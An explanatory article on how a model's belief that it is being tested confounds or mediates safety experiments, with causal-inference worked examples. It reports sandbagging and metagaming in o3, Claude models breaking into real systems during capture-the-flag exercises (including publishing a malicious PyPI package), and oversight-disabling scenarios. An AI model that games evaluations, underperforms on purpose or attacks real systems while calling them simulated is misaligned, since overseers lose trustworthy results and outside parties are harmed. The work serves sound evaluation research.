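# A model's belief that it is being tested as a hidden confounder in behavioral experiments

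## What does a model's belief that it is being tested do to an experiment?

Nobody can yet predict from a large language model's internal numbers how it will act in a given situation, so researchers run experiments. They put the model in a staged situation many times and count how often it does whatever they are worried about. But the model may recognize that the situation is staged and act differently because of it, and researchers cannot observe that recognition directly. Their findings may then apply only to how the model behaves in tests, not to how it behaves in general.

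*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) analyzes scenarios including Sandbagging QA, which follows the usual experimental design. "Sandbagging" means doing badly on purpose. The model answers a set of questions and learns along the way that scoring above some threshold will block its release. In a second version, scoring below the same threshold will block it. Everything else stays the same, so if the model sandbags more often in one version, the researchers can attribute the difference to the incentive.

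Researchers and developers use results like these to predict what a model will do once people use it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* divides the tests into two kinds. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as finding software vulnerabilities or answering questions about making biological agents. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do, such as resisting shutdown or telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use such results in their safety frameworks to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. If a model did well or badly because it believed it was being tested, those decisions rest on a result that may not hold outside the test.

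### The fact, the ability and the belief in use

Evaluation awareness ("the belief" for short) is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. "Belief" here means an internal state that can affect what the model does, and implies nothing about consciousness. Researchers often look for the belief by having a second model judge the first model's written reasoning. Under the fairly strict judge prompt in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), neither writing "I'll help with this task" nor merely mentioning formatting instructions counts as showing awareness.

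Three separate matters are easily confused here. The first is whether the situation is a test, which is a fact about the world. The researchers who built the scenario usually know the answer, but the distinction between tests and real use is less clear than it looks. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that ordinary users sometimes probe a model with tricks for getting around its safeguards, so real traffic contains tests too.

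*EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats awareness as the ability to tell a test from real use when asked, and scores how well models sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. A good score may overstate this ability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) raises the concern that a model may be reacting to surface features of benchmarks, such as their format, without recognizing the context at all.

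A model's belief that it is being tested can change the behavior under study only if the belief is active while the model acts and the model uses it. We can't infer such a belief from the fact that the model is being tested or from its ability to recognize tests. A model might perfectly sort transcripts of tests from those of real use, yet never consider during a task whether it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues argue that asking it afterwards does not help much, because an answer in a separate exchange does not reveal what the model recognized in the original one. They cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than its predecessor when asked, but mentioned them less often unprompted. A model can also make more use of the same information in one setting than in another. Both versions of Sandbagging QA tell the model outright that it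 is in an evaluation, but over the training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the version where a high score blocked release.

### When the belief and the fact come apart

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

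In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where programmers get most add-on software for Python. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its reasoning, the model mostly wrote that the internet was simulated. It was right that it was in a test, but wrong in its stated belief that everything it could reach was part of the test.

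Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), largely accepted these statements and said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

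Two of its experiments explain the change. In one, researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies read 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, whereas during the incident the model had clearly done so at about 1% of its actions. In the other, the researchers edited the evidence at a chosen point in the transcript and reran the model from there. When the model saw evidence of a real system just before committing to the upload, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, though in 22% of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

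So the model's stated belief changed a lot, but its behavior hardly changed. Perhaps the statements did not reflect the belief the model was acting on, or perhaps no belief about the setting was driving the behavior by then and the model was continuing what it had started. These reruns cannot show which explanation is right.

The other incidents also differ from one another. When researchers began an internal research model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model backed off within ten turns in every rerun. It never backed off within ten turns when the statement said the situation was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real did not change its behavior. A banner forbidding access cut the rate of action against the target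 from about 69% to 23%, which suggests that this model's behavior depended on whether it believed it had permission.

### Some causal vocabulary

Statisticians define an effect by comparing *potential outcomes*. For a person with a headache, these might be the pain an hour from now after taking an aspirin and the pain an hour from now without it. The aspirin's effect is the difference between the two, which nobody can observe for one person because only one of the outcomes happens. *Randomization* makes it possible to estimate the average effect across a group. If a teacher flips a coin for each pupil to decide who gets breakfast, the two groups differ only by chance in everything except breakfast, so the gap in their average test scores estimates breakfast's average effect.

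A *confounder* is a common cause of the factor under study and the outcome. A larger fire, for example, brings more fire engines and also does more damage, so comparing only engines and damage would make fire engines look destructive. A *mediator* carries an effect from cause to outcome, as thirst does when salty food makes people drink. A *latent variable* affects the data without being observed itself, as a pupil's mathematical ability affects the answers a teacher sees.

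Five letters cover what an experiment on a model involves.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The factor the experimenter varies | Whether the scenario threatens the model with replacement |
| B | The belief, a latent variable | 1 if the model takes the situation for a test, 0 if not |
| Y | The behavior | Whether the model disables its oversight |
| V | A measured sign of the belief | A remark such as "this looks like a test" |
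| Z | A randomized hint | A sentence, added on a coin flip, describing the situation as real use |

Let Y(a) be the behavior a run would produce with the factor A set to a. The average effect of A is the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0). This is easier to estimate for a language model than for a human patient, because researchers can start fresh copies of the model from the same point under both settings. The model's belief B that it is being tested is harder to handle, because researchers don't set it directly. Let Y(a, b) be the behavior with the factor at a and the belief at b. A decision about release depends mostly on Y(a, 0), the model's behavior when it believes the situation is real. The experiment measures Y(a, B), where B is whatever belief the scenario happened to produce. How much this difference matters depends on how B is causally related to A and the behavior, and in particular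 on whether changing A also makes the scenario look more like a test.

### The human precedent

Psychologists encountered this problem long ago. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) reported that when he asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favor, they replied "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment replied "Where?" He argued that volunteers want to be good subjects, so they try to work out what the experimenter hopes to find. He called the cues that reveal this the *demand characteristics* of the experiment. In one study, his laboratory put people alone in a comfortable, well-lit room for four hours, without depriving them of anything. Those who had signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button showed more of the supposed symptoms of sensory deprivation than a control group without the button, on 13 of 14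 measures.

The related Hawthorne effect is named after a factory near Chicago where output rose between 1924 and 1933 among workers under close study. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) distinguishes this effect, a change in behavior that comes from knowing one is observed, from a demand effect, which comes from trying to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

Later reviews report less dramatic effects than the textbook stories. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies designed to detect the effect, of which 12 gave some statistically significant evidence of it. The pooled odds ratio was 1.17, a small effect, and the studies differed so much that the reviewers doubted there was a single effect to measure. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* covers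 52 studies and reports an average shift toward the hypothesis of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect in a new study would be expected to fall between a large shift toward the hypothesis and a moderate shift away from it.

Some large experiments found no demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson told a randomly chosen subset of their more than 12,000 participants what the researchers expected, and the treatment effects did not change. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) found that the same kind of information changed what people thought the study was about but not how they behaved. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that good design normally deals with these effects.

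Taking part in a study can change behavior in every group, and a comparison between groups can miss this. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues ran a trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination, which they discuss in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (2022). Uptake rose in both arms while public health data showed a decline. They suspected that taking part in the trial caused the rise. If so, the comparison between arms might still be sound, but the level of uptake in either arm would be a poor guide to ordinary practice. Safety tests of AI models often report levels of this kind.

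It is doubtful how far the reassuring results apply to models. A survey respondent has little stake in the researcher's hypothesis. Models, by contrast, go through long training that scores their behavior, often in simulated settings. Anthropic suspects that this may incline its models to conclude that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

Psychologists can also deceive their subjects under known rules and debrief them afterwards. Orne had limited trust in debriefing because of what he called a "pact of ignorance", in which neither the subject nor the experimenter wants to discover that the subject saw through the study, since the data would then be lost. A model's account of itself is even weaker evidence. When Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript and asked about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the researchers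 described its answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time.

### Why the belief can push behavior either way

A common concern is that a model behaves better because it is being watched. O'Brien describes models that present themselves as more cooperative than they would be in use, because they must look safe to be released. The evidence is mixed. In their survey of earlier work, Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which models often behaved more safely when they mentioned being tested, and another in which adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on answers.

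A model may also behave worse when it believes it is being tested, because nothing seems to be at stake. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the capture-the-flag situation and counted severely harmful actions over 150 runs. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had treated the situation as fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the machines were real but took the people it met for bots or actors. Anthropic acknowledges that the models were correct to call the setting a simulation, so their rates may overstate how often they would cause harm in a real situation. This is not very reassuring, because in the original incidents the models said the same thing about systems that were real. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* also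 found that reasoning models were more prone to unsafe or deceptive output when a prompt seemed to be a test.

A model may also try to do whatever it thinks the test rewards, which can mean either. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this kind of thinking *metagaming*, meaning reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. It is broader than evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves well only because a monitor might catch it is metagaming even if it never asks whether it is in a test. The model may also guess wrong about the grader. It may correctly see that researchers are testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, and still conclude that obeying a dangerous instruction will score best.

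Schoen and Nitishinskaya's figures for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, show that metagaming and conduct are only loosely related. In Sandbagging QA, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples between the end of the training stage they studied and release, while misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. These declines could mean that the model had learned to act well for good reasons or that it had stopped writing its metagaming down, and the researchers could not yet tell which. Coding the belief as 0 or 1 therefore leaves out what the model thinks it is expected to do in the test. Two models can both be certain that they are being tested and do opposite things because they disagree about what is expected.

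## Is the belief a confounder, a mediator or both?

Whether the belief is a confounder, a mediator or both depends on how the runs came to differ in the factor under study. Suppose a coin flip decides which runs contain a threat to replace the model. The belief can't influence the coin flip, so it can't be a confounder, but it may be a mediator that carries part of the threat's effect on behavior. Suppose instead that researchers compare runs in which the model happened to read about its replacement with runs in which it did not. The belief may have influenced both what the model read and how it behaved, which would make it a confounder. Analysts need to know which case they are in, because adjusting for a confounder removes bias, while adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect they want to measure.

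A causal diagram, which shows variables as points and draws arrows from causes to effects, helps to keep track of whether the belief is a confounder, a mediator or both. *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)* (Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf, 2025) argues that people who evaluate language models should make such diagrams explicit, because the diagram and the question being asked together determine which variables to hold fixed.

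### When the experimenter sets the factor

When the threat (A) is randomized, it affects the model's behavior (Y) both directly and through the model's belief that it is being tested (B). The threat makes the scenario look staged, and the resulting belief changes what the model does. Because the threat is assigned at random, the belief has no influence on it, so the belief is a mediator and not a confounder.

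The arrow from A to B is often hard to remove. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an update to Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, invents scenarios to test another. Some cues that a scenario is a test come from poor staging, such as implausible users or tools that return inconsistent results, and better staging can remove them. Others come from the task itself, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals. Anthropic keeps many of these because they provoke the behavior under study, and removing them would change the purpose of the test. A threat of replacement is one such cue, and if it looks staged, the experimenter can't remove the staged look without removing the threat.

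The randomized comparison still gives a valid estimate of the threat's effect inside the test. But the same threat might arouse much less suspicion in real use, so the estimate may lack external validity. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* discusses this problem.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers run a model 2,000 times in an office scenario. A coin flip decides whether each run contains a threat to replace the model, and 1,000 runs fall in each arm. The researchers count misconduct, such as disabling oversight. Suppose also that we can see whether the model believes it is being tested.

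| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the belief | 20% | 80% |
| Misconduct when the belief is absent | 10% | 20% |
| Misconduct when the belief is present | 1% | 2% |
| Misconduct in all runs | 8.2% | 5.6% |

Without the threat, the model lacks the belief in 800 of 1,000 runs and commits misconduct in 80 of them. It holds the belief in the other 200 and commits misconduct in 2, so the overall rate is 8.2%. With the threat, the model lacks the belief in only 200 of 1,000 runs and commits misconduct in 40 of them. It holds the belief in the other 800 and commits misconduct in 16, so the overall rate is 5.6%.

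The threat doubles the rate of misconduct whether or not the model believes it is being tested, yet the overall rate is lower with the threat than without it. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because the threat moves most runs into the group where misconduct is rare.

The *total effect* is the difference the experiment measures. If B(a) is the belief a run would form with the factor at a, the total effect is the mean of Y(1, B(1)) minus the mean of Y(0, B(0)), which is 5.6 − 8.2 = −2.6 percentage points. This is how much adding the threat changes misconduct in this test, including the effect of the suspicion it arouses. Holding the belief fixed would give the wrong value for the total effect, as Leeb and colleagues warn about mediators in general.

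The *controlled direct effect* holds the belief at one chosen value. With the belief absent it is the mean of Y(1, 0) minus the mean of Y(0, 0), or 20 − 10 = +10 points. It answers the question "What would the threat do to a model that took the situation for real throughout?" With the belief present, the controlled direct effect is only 2 − 1 = +1 point. (Natural direct and indirect effects, which split the total effect into two parts, are different quantities again.)

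For a decision about release, +10 is usually the more relevant number, but it isn't quite a forecast of the effect in real use, because a real threat might also make a model suspect a test. If real threats raised the belief from 0% to 30% of cases, misconduct would rise from 10% to 14.6%, an increase of 4.6 points. The total effect in real use depends on how often models suspect a test there, which the experiment does not measure.

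Reading the +10 off the table also requires an unstated assumption that, within each arm, the runs with the belief don't differ from the others in any other way that affects misconduct. Randomizing the threat doesn't ensure this, because it doesn't randomize the belief. In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) propose designs for human respondents that estimate the controlled direct effect by giving or withholding information about the mediator, which gives the experimenter some control over it.

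### Treatments that change unstated beliefs

Political scientists have studied the arrow from A to B in some detail. They often describe an imaginary situation, change one attribute at random and compare the answers. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that readers who learn one attribute will revise their beliefs about others. If a survey calls a country a democracy, people also become more likely to place it in Europe. Two versions of a survey are *information equivalent* if each respondent would hold the same background beliefs under either one. In the notation used here, this means B(1) = B(0) for every respondent, where B is now any background belief that could affect the answer. When the versions are not information equivalent, the effect of the wording can be very different from the effect of the attribute, and can have the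 opposite sign, as in the replacement example.

Dafoe and colleagues tested this on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. The survey also included questions about ten background features of the country, such as its religion, wealth and trade with the United States. These questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that respondents would be less likely to treat the features as results of its present form of government. In the basic version of the survey, the answers to all ten questions differed between people who read "democracy" and those who read "not a democracy". Dafoe and colleagues call a check for an effect where there should be none a *placebo test*.

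Asking respondents to think of the country in the abstract did not help. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength narrowed the gaps on those features and closely related ones, but left large gaps on religion, race and region. The most effective approach was a story in which something close to chance decided whether the country remained a democracy. In both versions, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy. In one, the president died and the army took over, while in the other, the president survived and the country stayed democratic. This greatly reduced most gaps, but it also narrowed the question to countries where the assassination of a president can end democracy.

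A safety test could borrow this idea. Both arms might contain the same memo, announcing that the company will replace half of its AI agents, chosen by lot. Only the result of the draw would vary. If the memo looks equally staged whatever the result, the belief will be equally common in both arms and can't reverse the comparison, but it can still shrink the measured effect. Suppose the memo produces the belief in 80% of runs in both arms of the invented example. Misconduct is then 2.8% without the threat and 5.6% with it. The difference has the right sign, but at 2.8 points it is less than a third of the effect on a model that believes the situation is real.

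The details of such a design can also undermine it. Dafoe and colleagues used a lottery in a survey about firms that offer childcare, which reduced but did not remove the differences in background beliefs. They suspect that respondents who won a place inferred that the firm had many places to give, while those who lost inferred that it had few. An AI agent that learns it lost a draw might similarly wonder why the scenario was written so that it lost.

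Language models make inferences of this kind too. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o mini play a shopper and decide whether to buy each of 40 products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price. Only the price changed between prompts, but when the researchers asked the model to fill in other details, higher prices led it to give a higher price at the last purchase, a higher price for the competing product and a later expiry date. Human respondents bought less as the price rose, while the simulated shoppers bought most at middling prices.

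Gui and Toubia trace this to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The price is $5" may mean that an experimenter set the price to $5, or that the shopper came across a product that costs $5. In the second case, the price carries information about the shop, the brand and the rest of the market. Models learn mostly from text about a world where prices are not random, so they tend to read the prompt the second way. Similarly, a message saying that the model will be replaced this afternoon may suggest, among other things, a safety test.

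Gui and Toubia's attempts to fix the problem show how hard it may be for safety testers to solve. Adding the shopper's age, income and similar details helped somewhat. When they added the price of the competing product, the simulated shoppers in the Coca-Cola example bought Coke if and only if it cost no more than its rival, presumably because the prompt had drawn so much attention to the comparison. Revealing the design worked best. They told the model that the price was drawn at random and asked it to predict the customer's choice, which cut the error in every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. A safety tester can't do the same, because telling a model about the experiment would make it believe it is being tested, which the tester wants to avoid. Gui and Toubia also want a model to predict someone else's behavior, while a safety test examines the model's own.

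Attempts to reduce the belief can also change the factor being studied, and so fail information equivalence in the other direction. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, stated awareness in Claude models fell by a median of 47%. Misaligned behavior stayed about the same in most models, but several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was because the opportunities for misconduct now came later, amid more ordinary material, and some models missed them.

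In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each message and keep the one that a copy of the tested model rated most like real use. Scores for concerning behavior rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. The new audits were less overt, more gradual and longer. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier score had come from drastic acts such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits never created the situation that triggered these acts. Comparing its scores before and after does not isolate the effect of the belief, because the model faced a different test.

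### When the belief is a confounder

In a second version of the invented office, nobody randomizes the threat, and the memo about the replacement is in the mailbox in all 2,000 runs. The model reads it in 1,000 of them, and the researchers compare those runs with the other 1,000. A model that suspects a test may search the mailbox for a trap, and may also behave well because of its suspicion. Arrows now run from the belief (B) to reading the memo (A) and from the belief to behavior (Y).

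Suppose the counts are the same as in the table, but 80% of the runs that read the memo held the belief beforehand, compared with 20% of the others. The raw difference of −2.6 points no longer estimates any effect of the memo, because it compares a mostly suspicious group with a mostly unsuspicious one. Researchers should instead compare runs with the same belief and then average the differences. Half of all runs hold the belief, so the average effect of reading the memo is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = +5.5 points, provided nothing else confounds the comparison. The same 2,000 transcripts therefore support an effect of −2.6 or +5.5 points, depending on whether reading the memo affects the belief or the belief affects reading the memo. Researchers cannot determine this from the counts, so they have to know how the runs came about.

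Sometimes the belief is itself the factor under study, as when researchers compare refusals in transcripts that mention a test with refusals in transcripts that do not. The most obvious confounder is then the prompt. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* notes that the prompts that elicit remarks about testing are often ones that a model tends to refuse anyway. It therefore compares runs of the same question. Among questions that produced runs both with and without a remark about testing, the model still refused more often in the runs with one, though the gap was modest.

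Comparing runs of the same question doesn't remove every common cause. If the reasoning in one run happens to start by listing the dangers of a request, that may lead both to a refusal and to a remark that the request looks like a test. The refusal and the remark may also share mechanisms inside the model. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* located neurons that drive remarks about testing and found that they also make the model more likely to refuse. Holding these neurons at their usual level reduced refusals even in runs without such a remark. The remarks accounted for only 4–10% of the drop.

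*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* compares runs of Qwen3-32B by what the model thought the user was testing. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. This gap could arise simply because some requests both suggest a test of ability and are easier to comply with. To check, the researchers inserted remarks about what the user was testing into the reasoning of runs that had none, and 10 of the 11 remarks moved compliance in the expected direction. The difference is therefore at least partly causal, although the requests may still account for some of the original gap.

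Comparisons between models raise a similar problem. In the Petri 2.0 results, newer models generally scored better on alignment than their predecessors. Some also voiced suspicion more often, with Gemini 3 Pro doing so notably more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and recent Claude models much more than either. Training can improve a model's score by changing its disposition (what it tends to do when it believes a situation is real) or by changing how readily it suspects a test.

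If the question is how the new training changes the score, the belief is a mediator and the raw comparison is fine. But most readers of such results want to know whether the disposition improved, and for that question the raw comparison is confounded. Strictly speaking, the training is the common cause, and it distorts the comparison through the belief. The belief can differ even between closely related models. OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning than OLMo 3, and mentions of being tested appear roughly twice as often in its outputs.

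### Long audits, where it is both

In a Petri audit, the auditor receives a short instruction about what to test. It writes messages to the model over many turns (up to 30 in the main experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues) and makes up the results of any tool calls. Each message can depend on everything the model has written so far.

In a two-turn audit, an odd detail in the auditor's first message (A1) makes the model suspicious (B1), so its reply is guarded (Y1). The auditor reads that reply and tries a softer approach (A2). The new message and the lingering suspicion both influence what the model does next (Y2). The suspicion from turn one therefore mediates the first message's effect and also confounds the second's, because it influenced both the second message, through the guarded reply, and the later behavior.

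Epidemiologists call this *time-varying confounding*, and their standard example comes from HIV. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes a study of the drug zidovudine in which researchers had to account for patients' CD4 counts, a measure of immune function. The count is a confounder because it predicts both who will get the drug and who will survive. But earlier doses change the count, so it also mediates part of the drug's effect.

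An ordinary regression can include such a variable or leave it out, and neither works. Leaving it out keeps the effect of the second message confounded. Including it causes two problems, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes. The first is that it blocks part of the effect of the first message. Suppose an aggressive first message makes 80% of replies guarded, against 20% for a mild one, and that misconduct later follows 2% of guarded replies and 20% of open ones, regardless of which first message was sent. The aggressive message then lowers misconduct from 16.4% to 5.6%, but a regression that holds the type of reply fixed finds no effect of the first message.

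The other problem is that adjusting can create an association that wasn't there. A reply may be guarded because the message was aggressive or because the run was wary from the start. Among guarded replies, the ones that followed a mild message will come disproportionately from wary runs. If wary runs also behave better later, the mild message will seem to have caused an improvement that came from the wariness.

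The statistician James Robins developed the *g-methods* to handle this situation. The simplest to describe is g-computation. For a chosen pair of messages, it predicts how often each kind of reply would follow the first, and then averages the later behavior over those replies:

P(Y2 if the messages are a1 and a2) = Σ P(y1 | a1) × P(Y2 | a1, y1, a2), summing over the possible replies y1.

The averages of 16.4% and 5.6% above come from this calculation, with the second message held the same. A second method, the marginal structural model, weights each transcript by the inverse of the probability that the auditor would send the messages in it, given what the auditor had read. In the weighted data, the messages no longer depend on the replies. A third method, g-estimation, estimates the effect of the last message, removes it, and then does the same for each earlier message in turn.

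According to *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, the three methods need essentially the same assumptions. At each turn, the analyst must have measured everything that influences both the next message and later behavior. Each message being compared must have some chance of occurring after every kind of history. Messages the analyst treats as the same must have similar effects, and any statistical model used must be roughly correct.

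These methods can work in principle even though the belief is hidden, because the auditor can't see it either. The auditor reacts only to text, so an analyst who adjusts for all the text the auditor saw has blocked the path from the belief to the next message. In practice, hardly any two transcripts are the same, so analysts have to reduce them to a few categories such as "guarded" and "open". If the auditor responded to something the categories leave out, the confounding returns. Even a perfect analysis would give only the total effect of a series of messages. To find their effect on a model that never suspects a test, the analyst would need to know the belief at every turn.

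Researchers have an advantage over epidemiologists here because they also control the auditor. They can save a conversation at some point, continue it many times and choose the next message at random, so that nothing earlier in the conversation affects which message is sent. They can also limit how much the auditor reacts. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instructs its auditor to continue the scenario as set up and then stand back and observe. If the model is working on its own, the auditor may send only realistic automated notices, such as the output of a software check. The model's reply then has less influence on the next message, but the auditor can't follow up on anything interesting the model does.

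An auditor that adapts may also give different models different tests. In the procedure used by Ahlqvist and colleagues, a copy of the tested model advises the auditor on realism. GPT-5.5 took the purpose of the test into account in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8, and its audits drifted further from their instructions. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which varied whether auditors had sample transcripts, a real codebase or neither, reports that what auditors elicit can also depend on these materials.

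### Discarding transcripts that mention a test

One way to remove the belief's influence is to delete every transcript in which the model says it is being tested and analyze the rest. In the invented experiment this works fully, provided the model says so in every run where it holds the belief. Deletion leaves 800 runs without the threat and 200 with it. Misconduct is 10% without the threat and 20% with it, so the controlled direct effect is +10 points.

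Restricting the analysis to runs with or without the belief assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike. *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs* explains that restricting a sample conditions on a variable, just as including it in a regression does. The belief is a *collider*, a common effect of two variables, because both the threat and anything else that makes the model suspicious can cause it. Selecting on a collider makes its causes appear related even if they are not. If a college admits only people who have either excellent grades or great athletic talent, the athletes among its students will tend to have worse grades than the other students, even if grades and talent are unrelated among applicants.

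A variation on the example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose that in each arm 600 of the 1,000 runs are wary and 400 are trusting. When the model doesn't believe it is being tested, wary runs never contain misconduct and trusting runs contain it 20% of the time, with or without the threat. The threat therefore has no direct effect on a model without the belief, and if no run contained the belief, 8% of runs in either arm would contain misconduct.

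Without the threat, the model forms the belief in 200 wary runs, which the researchers delete. That leaves 400 wary and 400 trusting runs, with 80 cases of misconduct among 800, or 10%. With the threat, the model forms the belief in all 600 wary runs and 200 trusting ones. Deleting these leaves only 200 trusting runs, with 40 cases of misconduct, or 20%. The researchers see the same 10% and 20% as before and wrongly conclude that the threat doubles misconduct. The rates differ because the deletion left different mixes of wary and trusting runs in two arms that the coin flip had made alike.

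Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, criticize a common assumption in medical research that an unrepresentative sample distorts averages but leaves associations largely unchanged. Researchers who delete transcripts risk making the same mistake. They should at least report how many they deleted from each arm. If they deleted 20% from one arm and 80% from the other, the remaining runs may not be comparable.

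Deletion also fails if the model does not always mention its belief. In the original example, the threat really doubles misconduct. If the model mentions its belief in only half of the runs where it has one, deletion leaves 900 runs without the threat, with 81 cases of misconduct (9%), and 600 runs with the threat, with 48 cases (8%). The threat again appears to reduce misconduct.

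## How well can the belief be measured?

Deletion, like many other analyses, uses a measured sign (V) in place of the belief (B), so these analyses depend heavily on how closely the available signs follow the belief. Researchers can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, look for remarks about being tested in its written reasoning, calculate how likely it was to make such a remark, or read its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text.

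All of these signs are hard to check because nobody knows for certain what the model believed. Researchers usually know which prompts came from tests, so most published accuracy figures measure how well a sign identifies those prompts. A sign could identify every prompt correctly and still be wrong about what the model believed.

### Asking the model

*EvalDetectBench* asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five closed questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from live use. The transcript's score is the share of answers that pointed to a test.

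The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes each model's performance. If we pick one test transcript and one real transcript at random, the AUROC is the probability that the test transcript has the higher score, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did better than the company's other models.

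An AUROC of 0.8 would not be good enough for the invented office experiment. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the runs in which the model holds the belief and 20% of the runs in which it doesn't, which gives an AUROC of 0.8, and that its mistakes are unrelated to misconduct. The researchers delete the flagged runs and analyze the rest. Without the threat, 680 runs remain, 40 of them with the belief, and 9.5% contain misconduct. With the threat, 320 runs remain, 160 of them with the belief, and 11.0% contain misconduct. The threat seems to raise the misconduct rate by 1.5 percentage points, but its effect on a model without the belief is 10 points. Statistical corrections can remove some of this bias if researchers know the detector's error rates.

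The choice of questions affects the result. An earlier benchmark used the same five questions for every model, chosen for their performance on GPT-4.1. *EvalDetectBench* uses a fifth of the transcripts to pick the best combination for each model from a pool of 20 questions. This raised the AUROC by as much as 0.08 for some models and gave no improvement for others. No question was selected for all six models in this comparison.

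Models also give answers that are hard to reconcile. GPT-5.4 almost never said that the motive behind transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work was to measure performance, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it nearly always said a benchmark. Both answers are defensible because these benchmarks consist of realistic tasks, but it isn't clear which one corresponds to the belief that might change the model's behavior. Models also disagreed about a prompt that said someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took this as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 thought that real work gets reviewed too.

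A less obvious problem is that transcripts of real use usually come from many different models. *EvalDetectBench* had six models judge how much real coding sessions, produced by the same six models, looked like tests. All the sessions were real, yet which model had produced them accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use. The cause was mostly writing style. When each judge saw only the user's first message and wrote its own reply, the effect shrank, and the requests from Opus 4.5's users now looked the most like tests.

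A model's AUROC therefore depends partly on which model produced the transcripts it classifies, and this can change the ranking of models. Even after the judge rewrote the last nine messages of each conversation, the model that produced the original still accounted for 9.9% of the variance.

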